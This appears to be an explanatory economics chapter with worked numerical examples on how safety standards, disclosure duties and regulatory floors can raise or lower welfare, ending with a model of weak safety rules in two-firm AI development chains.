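Suppose a product earns its maker a profit of 10, gives its buyers a surplus of 3 and causes external harm of 6. At α = 1, it adds 7 to welfare. A safety standard would cut the harm to 1. Complying costs some firms 2 and others 12, and only the firm knows its own cost. A high-cost firm would lose 2 by complying, so it leaves the market. The table shows the results for this product and for an otherwise identical product that causes harm of 20.

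| Welfare per firm | No standard | With the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 6, low-cost firm | 7 | 10 |
| Harm of 6, high-cost firm | 7 | 0 |
| Harm of 20, low-cost firm | −7 | 10 |
| Harm of 20, high-cost firm | −7 | 0 |

When the harm is 6, the standard raises welfare by 3 for every low-cost firm and lowers it by 7 for every high-cost firm. It raises expected welfare only if more than 70% of firms are low-cost. If half are, it lowers expected welfare by 2 per firm, even though it prevents five sixths of the harm from every firm that complies and all of it from those that leave.

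When the harm is 20, the unregulated product does more damage than it is worth, so even a standard that drove every firm out of the market would be better than no standard. A high-cost firm's exit then raises welfare by 7, and the standard raises welfare whatever the mix of firms.

The general result follows from comparing two averages. Let λ be the share of low-cost firms, k their cost of complying, and H₀ and H₁ the harm without and with the standard. Without the standard, each firm contributes W₀ = CS + αΠ − H₀. With it, each low-cost firm contributes W₁ = CS + α(Π − k) − H₁, and each high-cost firm leaves and contributes nothing. The standard therefore raises expected welfare if λW₁ > W₀, which can also be written as

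λ(H₀ − H₁ − αk) > (1 − λ)(CS + αΠ − H₀)

The left side is the gain from low-cost firms, which is the harm prevented minus the weighted cost of preventing it. The right side is the loss from high-cost firms, which is the value of their products minus the harm. If the harm exceeds the product's value to buyers and seller together, the right side is negative, and any standard that is worthwhile for low-cost firms passes the test.

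The break-even share of low-cost firms is W₀/W₁, so in the example it falls by ten percentage points for each extra unit of harm. It is 100% at harm of 3, 70% at 6, 30% at 10 and zero at 13. Below 3, the standard is wasteful even for low-cost firms, since they spend 2 to prevent less than 2. If firms differ in the harm they cause, H₀ can stand for the average across all firms, as long as every firm that complies reduces its harm to the same level. A regulator unsure whether the average is 6 or 20 can use its expected value. If the chance of 20 is thought to be one in four, the expected harm is 9.5 and the break-even share is 35%.

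A lower welfare weight on profit also makes the standard more likely to raise welfare, because the profit lost when firms leave counts for less. At α = 1/2, the standard in the example raises welfare if at least a third of firms are low-cost. At α = 0.3 or below, it raises welfare regardless of the share of low-cost firms.

The result also depends on what firms would do without the standard. Suppose customers' distrust or the threat of lawsuits already leads low-cost firms, but not high-cost firms, to take the precaution. The standard then adds no benefit at low-cost firms. With harm of 6, it still reduces welfare by 7 for each high-cost firm, so it lowers total welfare if there are any.

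The effect of exit on welfare also depends on where the departing firms' customers go. If low-cost firms can serve them on the same terms, each of these sales adds 10 to welfare instead of 7, and exit does no damage. But if the customers turn to an equally dangerous supplier that the rule does not cover, exit prevents no harm, and the standard's advantage when harm is high shrinks or disappears.

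The standard can also lower welfare when no firm exits. If complying cost high-cost firms 9 instead of 12, they would stay in the market with a profit of 1, but each would spend 9 to prevent 5 units of harm, a net loss of 4. The standard would then lower welfare unless at least four in seven firms were low-cost. If the harm were 20, the same high-cost firms would spend 9 to prevent 19, and the standard would be worthwhile for both types of firm.

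A regulator can avoid driving firms out of business by setting a milder standard. Suppose this standard cuts the harm from 6 to 3 and costs low-cost firms 1 and high-cost firms 6. All firms stay in business, and welfare rises by 2 for each low-cost firm and falls by 3 for each high-cost firm. If 65% of firms are low-cost, the milder standard raises expected welfare by 0.25, while the strict one lowers it by 0.5. But if the unregulated product causes harm of 20, a milder standard that prevents only 3 units would keep every firm in business and leave 17 units of harm in place.

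*Inequality-Aware Regulation* (2026) reaches a related result for a regulator that can require higher quality from a monopolist with hidden costs. Stricter requirements let a low-cost firm keep a larger information rent or make the firm more likely to shut down. This reduces the gains from regulating, so the regulator does best to intervene less than it would if it could see costs. These rents and closures do not depend on external harm, so a strict standard can be worth them if it prevents enough harm.

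### Setting a quantity or a price

A safety standard fixes a quantity, the amount of harm a firm must prevent. A regulator could instead charge firms for the harm they cause and let them decide how much to prevent. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), assuming the regulator must set the charge or the standard before it learns the firm's costs.

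Suppose it costs a firm θx + x²/2 to prevent x units of harm, where θ is 2 or 6 with equal probability and only the firm knows which. Each unit prevented is worth 10 to society. If the regulator charges 10 per unit of harm, the low-cost firm prevents 8 units and the high-cost firm prevents 4, which is the best amount for society in each case. The best uniform standard requires 6 units from each. The expected gain over no rule is 20 with the charge and 18 with the standard. The charge does better because the firm uses what it knows about its costs to decide how much harm to prevent.

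The standard can do better than the charge if the value of additional prevention drops quickly as firms do more of it. Suppose the value of one more unit is 28 − 3x when a firm already prevents x units. The best charge is still 10 and the best standard is still 6 units, but the expected gain is now 68 with the charge and 72 with the standard. Under the charge, a high-cost firm stops at 4 units, where another unit would be worth 16 and cost only 10, while the standard requires it to prevent 6.

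Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the charge is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of θ, C″ is the rate at which the cost of each extra unit rises, and B″ is the rate at which its value changes, which is negative if the value falls. In the example, σ² is 4 and C″ is 1. If the value is constant, B″ is 0 and the charge is better by 2. In the second version, B″ is −3 and the standard is better by 4. A standard is therefore better suited to hazards for which a small shortfall in safety does great damage, while a charge works better if each extra bit of safety is worth about the same.

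Weitzman compares the best charge with the best standard, so neither lowers welfare in his model, but a badly set charge or standard can. When each unit prevented is worth 10, welfare is lower than with no rule if the standard is above 12 units or the charge is above about 16. A charge also requires the regulator to measure the harm, which is difficult when accidents are rare. With a standard, the regulator can instead check for visible precautions, such as a sprinkler system or a second pilot.

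### Minimum quality standards

Many safety rules mainly protect buyers. Buyers can refuse to pay much for a product they distrust, but if they can't tell good sellers from bad ones, they offer every seller the same price. That price may be too low for the best sellers, who then leave. Average quality falls, the price falls with it, and more sellers leave. Economists call this a *lemons market*, after the American slang for a bad used car.

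In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland asked whether a minimum quality standard, such as a licensing requirement, can solve this problem. He found that a standard generally does not produce the ideal outcome but does raise welfare in some cases.

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers value a seller's work at its quality, and competition among buyers pushes the price up to the average quality on offer. A seller of quality s could earn 0.6s elsewhere. If every seller took part, the price would be 0.5, but the best sellers could earn almost 0.6 elsewhere, so they would leave. The price would then fall and drive out the next best, until nobody was left. If a licensing authority bars sellers with quality below 0.2, the average quality of the rest is 0.6, which is just enough to keep the best ones. The market then creates a surplus of 0.192 instead of none.

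Now suppose that sellers could earn only 0.4s elsewhere. Without a standard, they would all stay in the market at a price of 0.5, and total surplus would be 0.3. The same licensing rule would reduce the surplus to 0.288 by excluding the worst fifth of sellers, whose work is worth more to buyers than they could earn elsewhere. Quality is as hidden here as in the previous market, where the standard raised surplus.

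Metzger makes this point more generally in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agrees with Leland that markets with hidden quality tend to become lemons markets, and that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. He therefore argues that a lemons market alone does not justify licensing. He also finds that when suppliers' opportunity costs are decreasing, the market does not generally supply too little quality and licensing is not always desirable.

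Certification may be better than a minimum standard, even where the standard is better than none. Leland acknowledged this, according to a summary of his model on the blog Healthcare Economist. In the first version of the example, if a tester published every seller's quality, each seller could charge what the work was worth. Even the worst sellers could then stay, and the surplus would be 0.2 instead of 0.192. But certification and licensing both depend on someone being able to measure the quality that buyers cannot see, and if the authority can't measure it either, the licence will exclude the wrong sellers.

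A minimum standard can also reduce the price premium a firm needs to make protecting its reputation worthwhile. Suppose a firm with a good reputation spends 10 per unit and could secretly switch to a product that costs 4. It would save 6 on the next sale and then lose its reputation. At an interest rate of 10% per sale, honesty is worthwhile only if the firm earns a premium of at least 0.6 on every unit. If the standard rules out any product that costs less than 7 to make, the firm can save at most 3 by cheating, so a premium of 0.3 is enough. Buyers of the good product can therefore pay less, but buyers who preferred the cheapest product can no longer get it.

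The outcome depends partly on who sets the standard. Leland found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, which keeps out competitors. But Gehrig and Jost (1995) show in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* that suppliers may have an incentive to set and enforce quality standards themselves, although this incentive weakens as monitoring gets more expensive and the number of members grows. An industry with a few firms that can easily check on one another may therefore already have a standard without regulation, in which case a mandate would add less than it seems to.

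The finance economist Jonathan Berk goes further and argues that standards can hurt the consumers they are meant to protect. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2018), he explains that prices fall when a market contains charlatans, so customers already pay less in return for the risk. Forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. On this view, a regulator who counts the bad experiences a standard prevents but ignores this discount will overestimate the standard's benefits.

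Berk's argument depends on the price reflecting the risk, which requires buyers to bear the risk themselves and know roughly how large it is. External harm falls on outsiders, who get no discount for bearing it. In the earlier safety example, buyers would pay the same whether the product caused harm of 6 or 20 to outsiders, and its maker would earn a profit of 10 either way. Competition between such firms can reduce welfare further, since a lower price increases sales of a product that already does more damage than it is worth.

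## How disclosure duties can discourage testing

Unlike a minimum standard, which removes some products from the market, a disclosure duty lets every product stay if its maker tells buyers what it knows about the risks. This information helps buyers make better choices, but the duty can discourage firms from gathering it. A firm often has to pay for tests to find out how risky its product is, and it has less reason to test if it must publish a bad result. If enough firms stop testing, buyers can end up knowing less than they would without the duty.

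### When silence gives a firm away

A duty to disclose would be pointless if firms disclosed everything voluntarily, and *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that they often would. Suppose buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, only the seller knows how many are inside, and the law forbids lying. If the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Even a monopolist therefore does best to state the true number.

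Paul Milgrom made the same argument at about the same time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises it, starting with the firm that has the best news. That firm discloses, so buyers infer that any silent firm has worse news. The firm with the second-best news then discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Grossman thought a broad disclosure duty could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits over omitted facts would publish so much that buyers could no longer pick out what matters. But he urged extreme caution about this conclusion, since unravelling can fail when disclosure is costly. Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. If the seller may never have counted the apples in a box, buyers can't infer from a missing label that the box is empty.

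### Hiding among firms that never tested

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that do not know their own risks unless they pay to find out. Events in their model run as follows:

1. Each firm knows what a test would cost it, k. It does not know the harm h that its product will do, only how common each level of harm is.
2. The firm decides whether to pay k and learn h.
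3. If a disclosure duty applies, a firm that has learned h must reveal it. Otherwise it may stay silent.
4. The firm sets a price, and buyers compare the product's value to them with the price plus the harm they expect.

Each firm is the only seller of its product and pays no compensation for harm. Buyers cannot see whether the firm has tested. They bear the harm themselves, so the harm reduces consumer surplus and is not an externality.

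In a numerical example from the paper's appendix, the product costs nothing to make. Nine in ten potential buyers value it at 5 and the rest at 7. The harm is 4 for a quarter of products and 6 for the others, so the average harm is 5.5. A test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

Suppose there is no disclosure duty and only the firms with cheap tests run them. Out of every eight firms, four never test, three find a harm of 6 and one finds a harm of 4. The firm that finds 4 publishes the result, charges 1 and sells to everyone. The other seven stay silent. Buyers cannot tell these seven apart, so they expect the average harm of the group, which is (4 × 5.5 + 3 × 6)/7, or about 5.71.

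At that expected harm, only buyers who value the product at 7 will buy it, and a silent firm can charge them 1.29. A firm that finds a harm of 6 stays silent because it could charge only 1 if it disclosed the result. Buyers can't tell that it is hiding a result, since most silent firms never tested.

In general, the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm satisfies

E(h|N) = qE(h) + (1 − q)E(h | h ≥ E(h|N))

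N stands for non-disclosure, and q is the probability that a silent firm never tested. The first term covers firms that never tested, whose harm is average. The second covers firms that tested and are hiding a result at least as bad as buyers expect. If every firm has tested, q is 0 and the equation's only solution is the worst possible harm, which is Grossman's result.

### Why testing pays better without a duty

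Under a disclosure duty, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they expect a harm of 5.5. The firm charges 1.5, sells to one buyer in ten and earns 0.15 per potential buyer. If it tests, it has a one-in-four chance of earning 1 and a three-in-four chance of earning 0.1, an average of 0.325. Testing therefore adds 0.175 to the firm's expected earnings, which is less than the 0.2 that the cheapest test costs, so no firm tests.

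Without a duty to disclose, a firm that stays silent earns 0.129 whether or not it has tested. A firm that tests earns 1 if the result is good and 0.129 if it is bad, since it can keep a bad result to itself, for an average of 0.346. Testing therefore raises expected earnings by 0.218 before the cost of the test, so firms whose tests cost less than that run them.

If π(h) is a firm's profit when buyers expect harm h, the value of testing under a duty is

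E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Without a duty it is

∫ [π(h) − π(E(h|N))] f(h) dh, for h from 0 to E(h|N)

where f(h) is the density of products with harm h. The second value is always higher. One reason is that the firm can hide a bad result. The other is that buyers suspect untested firms of hiding something, which makes not testing less profitable. In the example, each reason accounts for half of the difference between 0.175 and 0.218.

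Earlier work identified parts of this incentive. Joseph Farrell modeled costly testing in a paper that circulated as *Voluntary disclosure* (1985) and appeared in 1986. In the working-paper version of *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain that firms in his model might learn less under a duty to disclose, but that he did not compare welfare.

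In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found a stronger version of the effect. When testing is free, as in their model, a seller tests and discloses the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers don't believe a silent seller who claims not to have tested, because the seller could have tested for free and hidden a bad result. They assume the worst, so the seller tests and publishes the result. Under mandatory disclosure, silence shows that the seller has not tested, so a seller who would rather be taken for average can choose not to test.

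### What buyers lose and gain

If firms' knowledge is held fixed, a duty to disclose helps buyers make better decisions, because they learn bad news as well as good and do not wrongly suspect untested firms of hiding bad results. But more firms test when there is no duty, so buyers hear good news more often and buy products they would otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell use two examples to show that either effect can be larger. The examples differ only in that 80% of products in the second have the lower harm of 4.

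| Per potential buyer | Lower harm in 25%, no duty | Lower harm in 25%, duty | Lower harm in 80%, no duty | Lower harm in 80%, duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that test | Half | None | Half | Half |
| Consumer surplus | 0.025 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Profit after testing costs | 0.138 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Welfare at α = 1 | 0.163 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Polinsky and Shavell report the welfare figures, and the split between buyers and firms follows from their numbers.

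In the first example, the duty lowers welfare from 0.163 to 0.15. Without it, a quarter of the firms that test discover that their products are relatively safe, and the buyers who value the product at 5 can then buy. When firms hide bad news, no one buys by mistake, because the only people who buy from silent firms value the product at 7 and would buy even if they knew the harm was 6. The duty lowers welfare at every welfare weight because buyers lose more than firms gain.

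In the second example, the duty raises welfare from 0.70 to 0.79. The same firms test under both regimes, so no information is lost. Without the duty, buyers expect a harm of only 4.67 from a silent firm, and everyone buys. When the true harm is 6, the product does nine in ten of them more harm than it is worth. The duty still lowers welfare if the regulator weights profit below about 0.18, because untested products cost buyers more when nobody suspects their makers.

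Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition for which regime is better. In the first example, the duty lowers welfare only within a narrow range, when the cheaper test costs between 0.175 and about 0.22. Below that range, half the firms test under either regime, and above it none do, so the duty makes no difference. The example shows that a disclosure duty can do harm, but not how often one does.

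### How much of a test's value the firm keeps

A disclosure duty discourages worthwhile tests when the firm captures too little of their value. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, under such a duty and with linear demand, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

For example, suppose a product costs nothing to make, and buyers who expect harm h buy 10 − p − h units at price p. The harm is 2 or 6 with equal probability. The firm's maximum profit is (10 − h)²/4, so it earns 16 if buyers know the harm is 2, 4 if they know it is 6, and 9 if they expect the average of 4. Testing raises its expected profit from 9 to 10, so a test is worth 1 to the firm. The most that society could gain from the product is (10 − h)²/2, which is twice the profit, so the test is worth 2 to society.

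This value to society assumes that everyone who should buy does. At the monopolist's prices, the actual gain from testing is 1.5. If every firm has the same testing cost, a duty can have three effects in this example:

- If a test costs less than 1, all firms test with or without the duty, and welfare is the same.
- If it costs between 1 and 1.5, firms test only without the duty, which therefore lowers welfare.
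- If it costs between 1.5 and 3.5, firms again test only without the duty, but the tests cost more than they are worth. The duty raises welfare by stopping them.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers should always have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell attribute their different result to his assumption that the seller captures the whole gain from a sale. Such a seller has the right incentive to test when disclosure is required, and tests too much when it is not. Shavell also found that buyers may need the right to keep quiet. An oil company that had to tell a farmer what lay under his field before buying it would have little reason to survey the land.

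A firm can also value a test more than society does. In Polinsky and Shavell's second example, a test is worth 0.22 to a firm under the duty but only 0.18 to society, because knowing the harm helps the firm get more money from the keenest buyers. A test costs 0.2, so firms test even though the cost exceeds the benefit to society. Welfare is 0.79 with the duty and would be 0.80 if no firm tested.

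Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider sellers who already have some idea of what a test will show. A woman who has lived in a house for ten years may suspect there is water under the foundations, and a surveyor could check. If owners must disclose what surveyors find, those who expect good news hire a surveyor just to show buyers that their houses are better than others. Owners who expect bad news avoid surveys so that buyers will assume their houses are average. The duty discourages surveys of the houses most likely to need repair.

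In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, the duty is still better than no duty, because without it sellers would hide bad news and buyers would not know to make repairs. The result can reverse if surveys cost some owners more than others, if buyers may take precautions without proof of a problem, or if owners can make repairs before selling. They also propose a compromise: the seller must disclose the findings only after both sides have signed the contract. She then no longer loses the sale over bad news, and the buyer still learns about the water.

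### Proving results and finding hidden ones

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can prove any result it reveals, for example by having a reputable independent body attest to it. If firms could not prove their results, buyers would ignore their claims, and testing would not help sales under either regime. No firm would then test in either example, and a disclosure duty would achieve nothing.

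Grossman's solution for sellers who cannot prove their product's quality is to offer a warranty. Buyers may be unable to verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. If the manufacturer promises full compensation for breakdowns, buyers no longer need to know the car's quality, and they suspect any manufacturer that offers less. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common. Bar-Gill and Porat suggest that a warranty against everything that might be wrong with a product could leave the seller bearing risks that the buyer should bear.

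Even a provable result may tell buyers little if the firm chooses the test. *Test Design* analyses sellers who choose both what to test and what to disclose, and finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. A regulator could improve buyers' information and reduce wasteful testing by raising the pass mark.

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can at least sometimes tell whether a firm has test results. If it never could, firms with bad results would claim not to have tested, and the duty would change nothing, so it would cause neither the harm in the first example nor the benefit in the second.

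Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that the state can tell whether a firm has tested its product but private auditors cannot. If auditors could tell, untested firms would pay them to certify that they had not tested. Buyers would conclude that any silent firm without a certificate was hiding bad results, and the outcome would be much the same as under a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell concede that the two assumptions are in some tension, but point out that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A duty can therefore do harm in their model only if the state can find out whether a firm has tested and the market cannot.

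Bar-Gill and Porat describe a simpler way for the market to find out. The buyer can ask whether the seller has investigated and received bad news. If the seller has to answer truthfully, the right to stay silent is worthless. The voluntary disclosure regime that Polinsky and Shavell compare with a duty therefore exists only where the law lets sellers mislead buyers who ask. Elsewhere, a formal duty may change little for buyers who know what to ask.

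Stronger enforcement may not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, considers a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. He finds that the seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller.

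Some buyers do not know that a risk exists, so a firm's silence does not make them suspicious. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a harmful side effect when more of its customers are unaware of it, because disclosure would alert them to the danger. This strengthens the case for a disclosure duty, since unaware buyers do not pay a silent firm less, unlike the buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

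### Requiring the test as well

To require the right amount of testing alongside disclosure, a regulator would need to know which tests are worth their cost. That depends on k, which only the firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because firms could no longer avoid bad news by staying ignorant.

Suppose every firm in the first example has to test. Firms whose test costs 1 expect to earn only 0.325 from sales, so they leave the market. The others stay and add 0.175 each to welfare. The average over all firms is 0.088, compared with 0.15 under the disclosure duty alone and 0.163 under no duty. A regulator that could identify the firms with cheap tests could require only those firms to test and reach 0.163, the same as under no duty.

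A testing duty also covers only the tests it lists. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not find out whether the smoke is toxic. If manufacturers must also disclose whatever else they learn, they have a reason to do only the required tests.

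Disclosure rules can also leave gaps between required tests. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes how American transplant centres report the condition of patients waiting for a liver. Sicker patients get higher priority, and centres must update test results at intervals ranging from seven days for the most seriously ill to a year, though they may report sooner. The paper cites research showing that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but tend to delay reporting improvements until the deadline. Because centres can stay silent between deadlines, organs go to the wrong patients.

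In their model, someone who always wants the same decision can run extra tests and submit only the favourable results. If tests are cheap enough to make this worthwhile, the authority should request more evidence after a favourable report than after an unfavourable one. A firm that reports that its product is safe would then face another test, while one that admits a danger might not.

### When the firm pays for the harm

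The analysis so far has assumed that buyers bear all the harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take enough care to avoid paying, so buyers still bear the remaining harm, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better.

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation do not care how risky the product is, so the firm neither gains by publishing good news nor loses by publishing bad news. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure are then equivalent. Information still affects what people buy, because a firm that discovers a higher risk expects more claims and raises its price. Unlike voluntary disclosure, prices reflect bad news as well as good.

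Strict liability makes the disclosure duty harmless but does not always increase testing. In the first example, if compensation has no administrative cost, a test is again worth 0.175 to a firm. No firm tests, and welfare is 0.15 with or without the duty, less than the 0.163 under voluntary disclosure without liability.

Equivalence also fails if buyers can reduce the harm themselves, for example by taking a drug with food. Fully compensated buyers have no reason to take such precautions, so courts need to deny compensation to careless buyers. Polinsky and Shavell show that under this rule a firm wants to disclose even bad news, because buyers who know the risk take the right precautions and make fewer claims.

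When a product harms people other than its buyers and the firm does not have to pay for the harm, good test results do little for sales. If a bad result would also lead a regulator to ban the product, a firm that must disclose its results stands to lose much more than it gains by testing, whether it makes solvents or AI models. It might turn down even a free test, unless the test could help it make the product safer at a cost it was willing to pay.

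## Rules for development chains and races between firms

The models so far cover each firm separately. When several firms contribute to one product, or compete to be first with it, a rule for one of them also changes what the others do. AI products often involve at least two firms. For example, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually starts with another company's general-purpose model and adapts it for clinics, so the software's safety depends on both companies.

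In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a chain of this kind and find that requiring a minimum safety level from only the second firm can make the product less safe than having no rule.

### Two firms, one product

In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number that starts at zero. Events run as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or *floor*, for one firm or both.
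2. A general-purpose developer raises safety to x, at a cost of c₀x².
3. A specialist raises it further, from x to y, at a cost of c₁(y − x)².
4. The product earns revenue of ry. The developer receives a share δ and the specialist receives the rest.

Revenue rises with safety because customers pay more for a safer product. The costs are squared because each further improvement is harder than the last. The firms' payoffs are

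Developer: δry − c₀x²

Specialist: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the next unit would cost it more than the half unit of revenue it receives. It therefore adds 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer makes the same calculation and also provides 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875 each and 0.375 together.

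### A weak floor on the specialist

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the firms already provide. Under this rule, if the developer invests nothing in safety, the specialist has to provide all 0.49 itself. That costs the specialist 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays. The developer receives 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then provides only the legal minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

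Without the floor, the developer would not do this. If it provided no safety, the specialist would add only 0.25 and the developer's share of revenue would be 0.125.

Safety falls only slightly at this floor, but the firms' joint payoff drops from 0.375 to about 0.25. The specialist loses more than the developer gains, because the work costs almost twice as much when one firm does nearly all of it as when two firms do half each.

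If a floor θ of up to 0.5 makes the specialist do more than it otherwise would, the developer earns θ/2 by doing nothing. This exceeds 0.1875 when θ is above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 therefore change nothing, while floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety to the floor. A floor just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by a quarter.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks, knowing the restaurants will do a final inspection. He adds that the study, which has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, does not measure the effect of any existing law.

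Laufer and colleagues prove that this result holds more generally. With costs of this form, some floor just below the unregulated level reduces safety whenever each firm gets part of the revenue. The harmful range widens as the developer's share grows. With the other parameters still at 1, it starts at 0.45 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue and at about 0.30 if it gets 80%.

The range of floors that reduce safety is also wider when one developer supplies several specialists, as the makers of large AI models do. With three identical specialists, the developer has more revenue at stake and provides 0.75 of safety without a rule, so each product reaches a safety level of 1. By the same formulas, floors between about 0.63 and 1 then reduce safety, in the worst case by more than a third.

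The firms might try to limit the damage by renegotiating their shares once they know the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' version of the 0.49 example, the firms choose the split that maximises their joint payoff. The developer then gets about 88% of the revenue and provides half the safety, and the joint payoff falls only from 0.375 to 0.370. But safety still falls to 0.49, so renegotiation doesn't protect the product's users.

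### Floors on both firms

Without regulation, the two firms do worse than they could. A firm that adds safety pays the whole cost but receives only half of the extra revenue. Both would gain if each added more, but neither can trust the other to do so. The specialist moves last and would gain most by breaking any promise of extra effort, and the developer knows this.

A rule can solve this problem by making the promise binding. With a floor of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist, each firm provides 0.5. Each earns 0.5 and spends 0.25, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, while safety doubles. No other combination of efforts would give the firms a higher joint payoff.

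The table compares several rules, with all parameters at 1 and an equal split.

| Floor | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 0.38 on specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 | 0.236 |
| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.250 |
| 1 on specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 | 0.414 |
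| 0.5 on developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.438 |
| 0.5 on developer, 1 on specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

A strong floor on the specialist alone raises safety, because the developer has to contribute enough to keep the specialist in business. But the developer contributes no more than that, so the specialist's whole profit goes to the developer. Above a floor of 2, the developer would lose money too, and the product would disappear.

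Laufer and colleagues point out in a revised version of their paper that a minimum safety standard for the developer alone never reduces safety in this model. The specialist moves after the developer and adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, so the developer cannot shift its duty to the specialist. However, the developer's customers benefit from the standard without paying for it, and the developer drops out if the standard is too high.

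Setting floors for both firms can still lower safety if the developer's floor is too low, because the developer can then provide less than it would without regulation. With a floor of 0.1 on the developer, floors on the specialist between 0.395 and 0.5 lower safety. This harmful range disappears only when the developer must provide at least the 0.25 it would provide anyway. This matters for laws such as the EU AI Act, which places different requirements on makers of general-purpose models and on companies that build applications with them.

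### What the regulator does not know

The result shows that one kind of rule can do harm, which a fully informed regulator would avoid by choosing floors of 0.5 and 1. Because both firms in this model know all the costs and revenues, and the regulator could know them too, the result does not by itself show that incomplete information makes a rule worse than no rule.

Incomplete information makes this mistake harder to avoid because the harmful range lies just below the safety level the firms would reach without regulation, and the regulator may not know that level. Once a floor is in force, nobody can observe what the firms would have done without it.

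Suppose the regulator knows the firms' costs but not r, the revenue that each unit of safety earns. The firms would reach r/2 without a rule, and floors on the specialist between 3r/8 and r/2 lower safety. The effect of a floor of 0.45 then depends on the firms' type:

- If r is above 1.2, the floor changes nothing.
- If r is between 0.9 and 1.2, it lowers safety.
- If r is between 0.225 and 0.9, it raises safety.
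- If r is below 0.225, the product disappears.

In an example with two equally likely types, r is 0.8 for the first and 1 for the second. The floor raises safety from 0.4 to 0.45 for the first type and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45 for the second, so average safety does not change. The firms' joint payoff falls by 0.061 for the first type and 0.128 for the second. If harm to outsiders falls in proportion to safety, expected harm does not change, so the floor lowers expected welfare whenever profit has a positive weight in welfare.

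The same regulator could do better by setting floors of 0.25 on the developer and 0.5 on the specialist. When r is 1, these floors change nothing, because the firms would choose these levels anyway. When r is 0.8, they raise safety from 0.4 to 0.5 and each firm's payoff from 0.12 to 0.1375. If the highest possible r is at most three times the lowest, setting both floors at the levels the firms would choose voluntarily at the highest r never reduces safety or either firm's payoff. The regulator needs to know roughly the range of r, but not its actual value. In this model, not knowing r does much more damage when the regulator also puts the rule on the wrong firm.

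### When customers do not pay for safety

Laufer and colleagues' model measures safety and the two firms' payoffs, but has no separate term for external harm. The firms care about safety only because it brings in revenue.

Counting harm to outsiders makes a weak floor look worse, because it lowers safety, and a stronger floor look better, because it raises safety. For example, a floor of 0.6 on the specialist alone raises safety by 0.1 but reduces the firms' joint payoff by 0.078. At α = 1, this floor raises welfare only if each unit of safety is worth more than about 0.78 to outsiders. Otherwise, welfare falls even though the product is safer.

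In the revised version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that if both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation, some weak safety floor lowers safety. This cannot happen if the firms would invest only in performance, because safety would already be zero.

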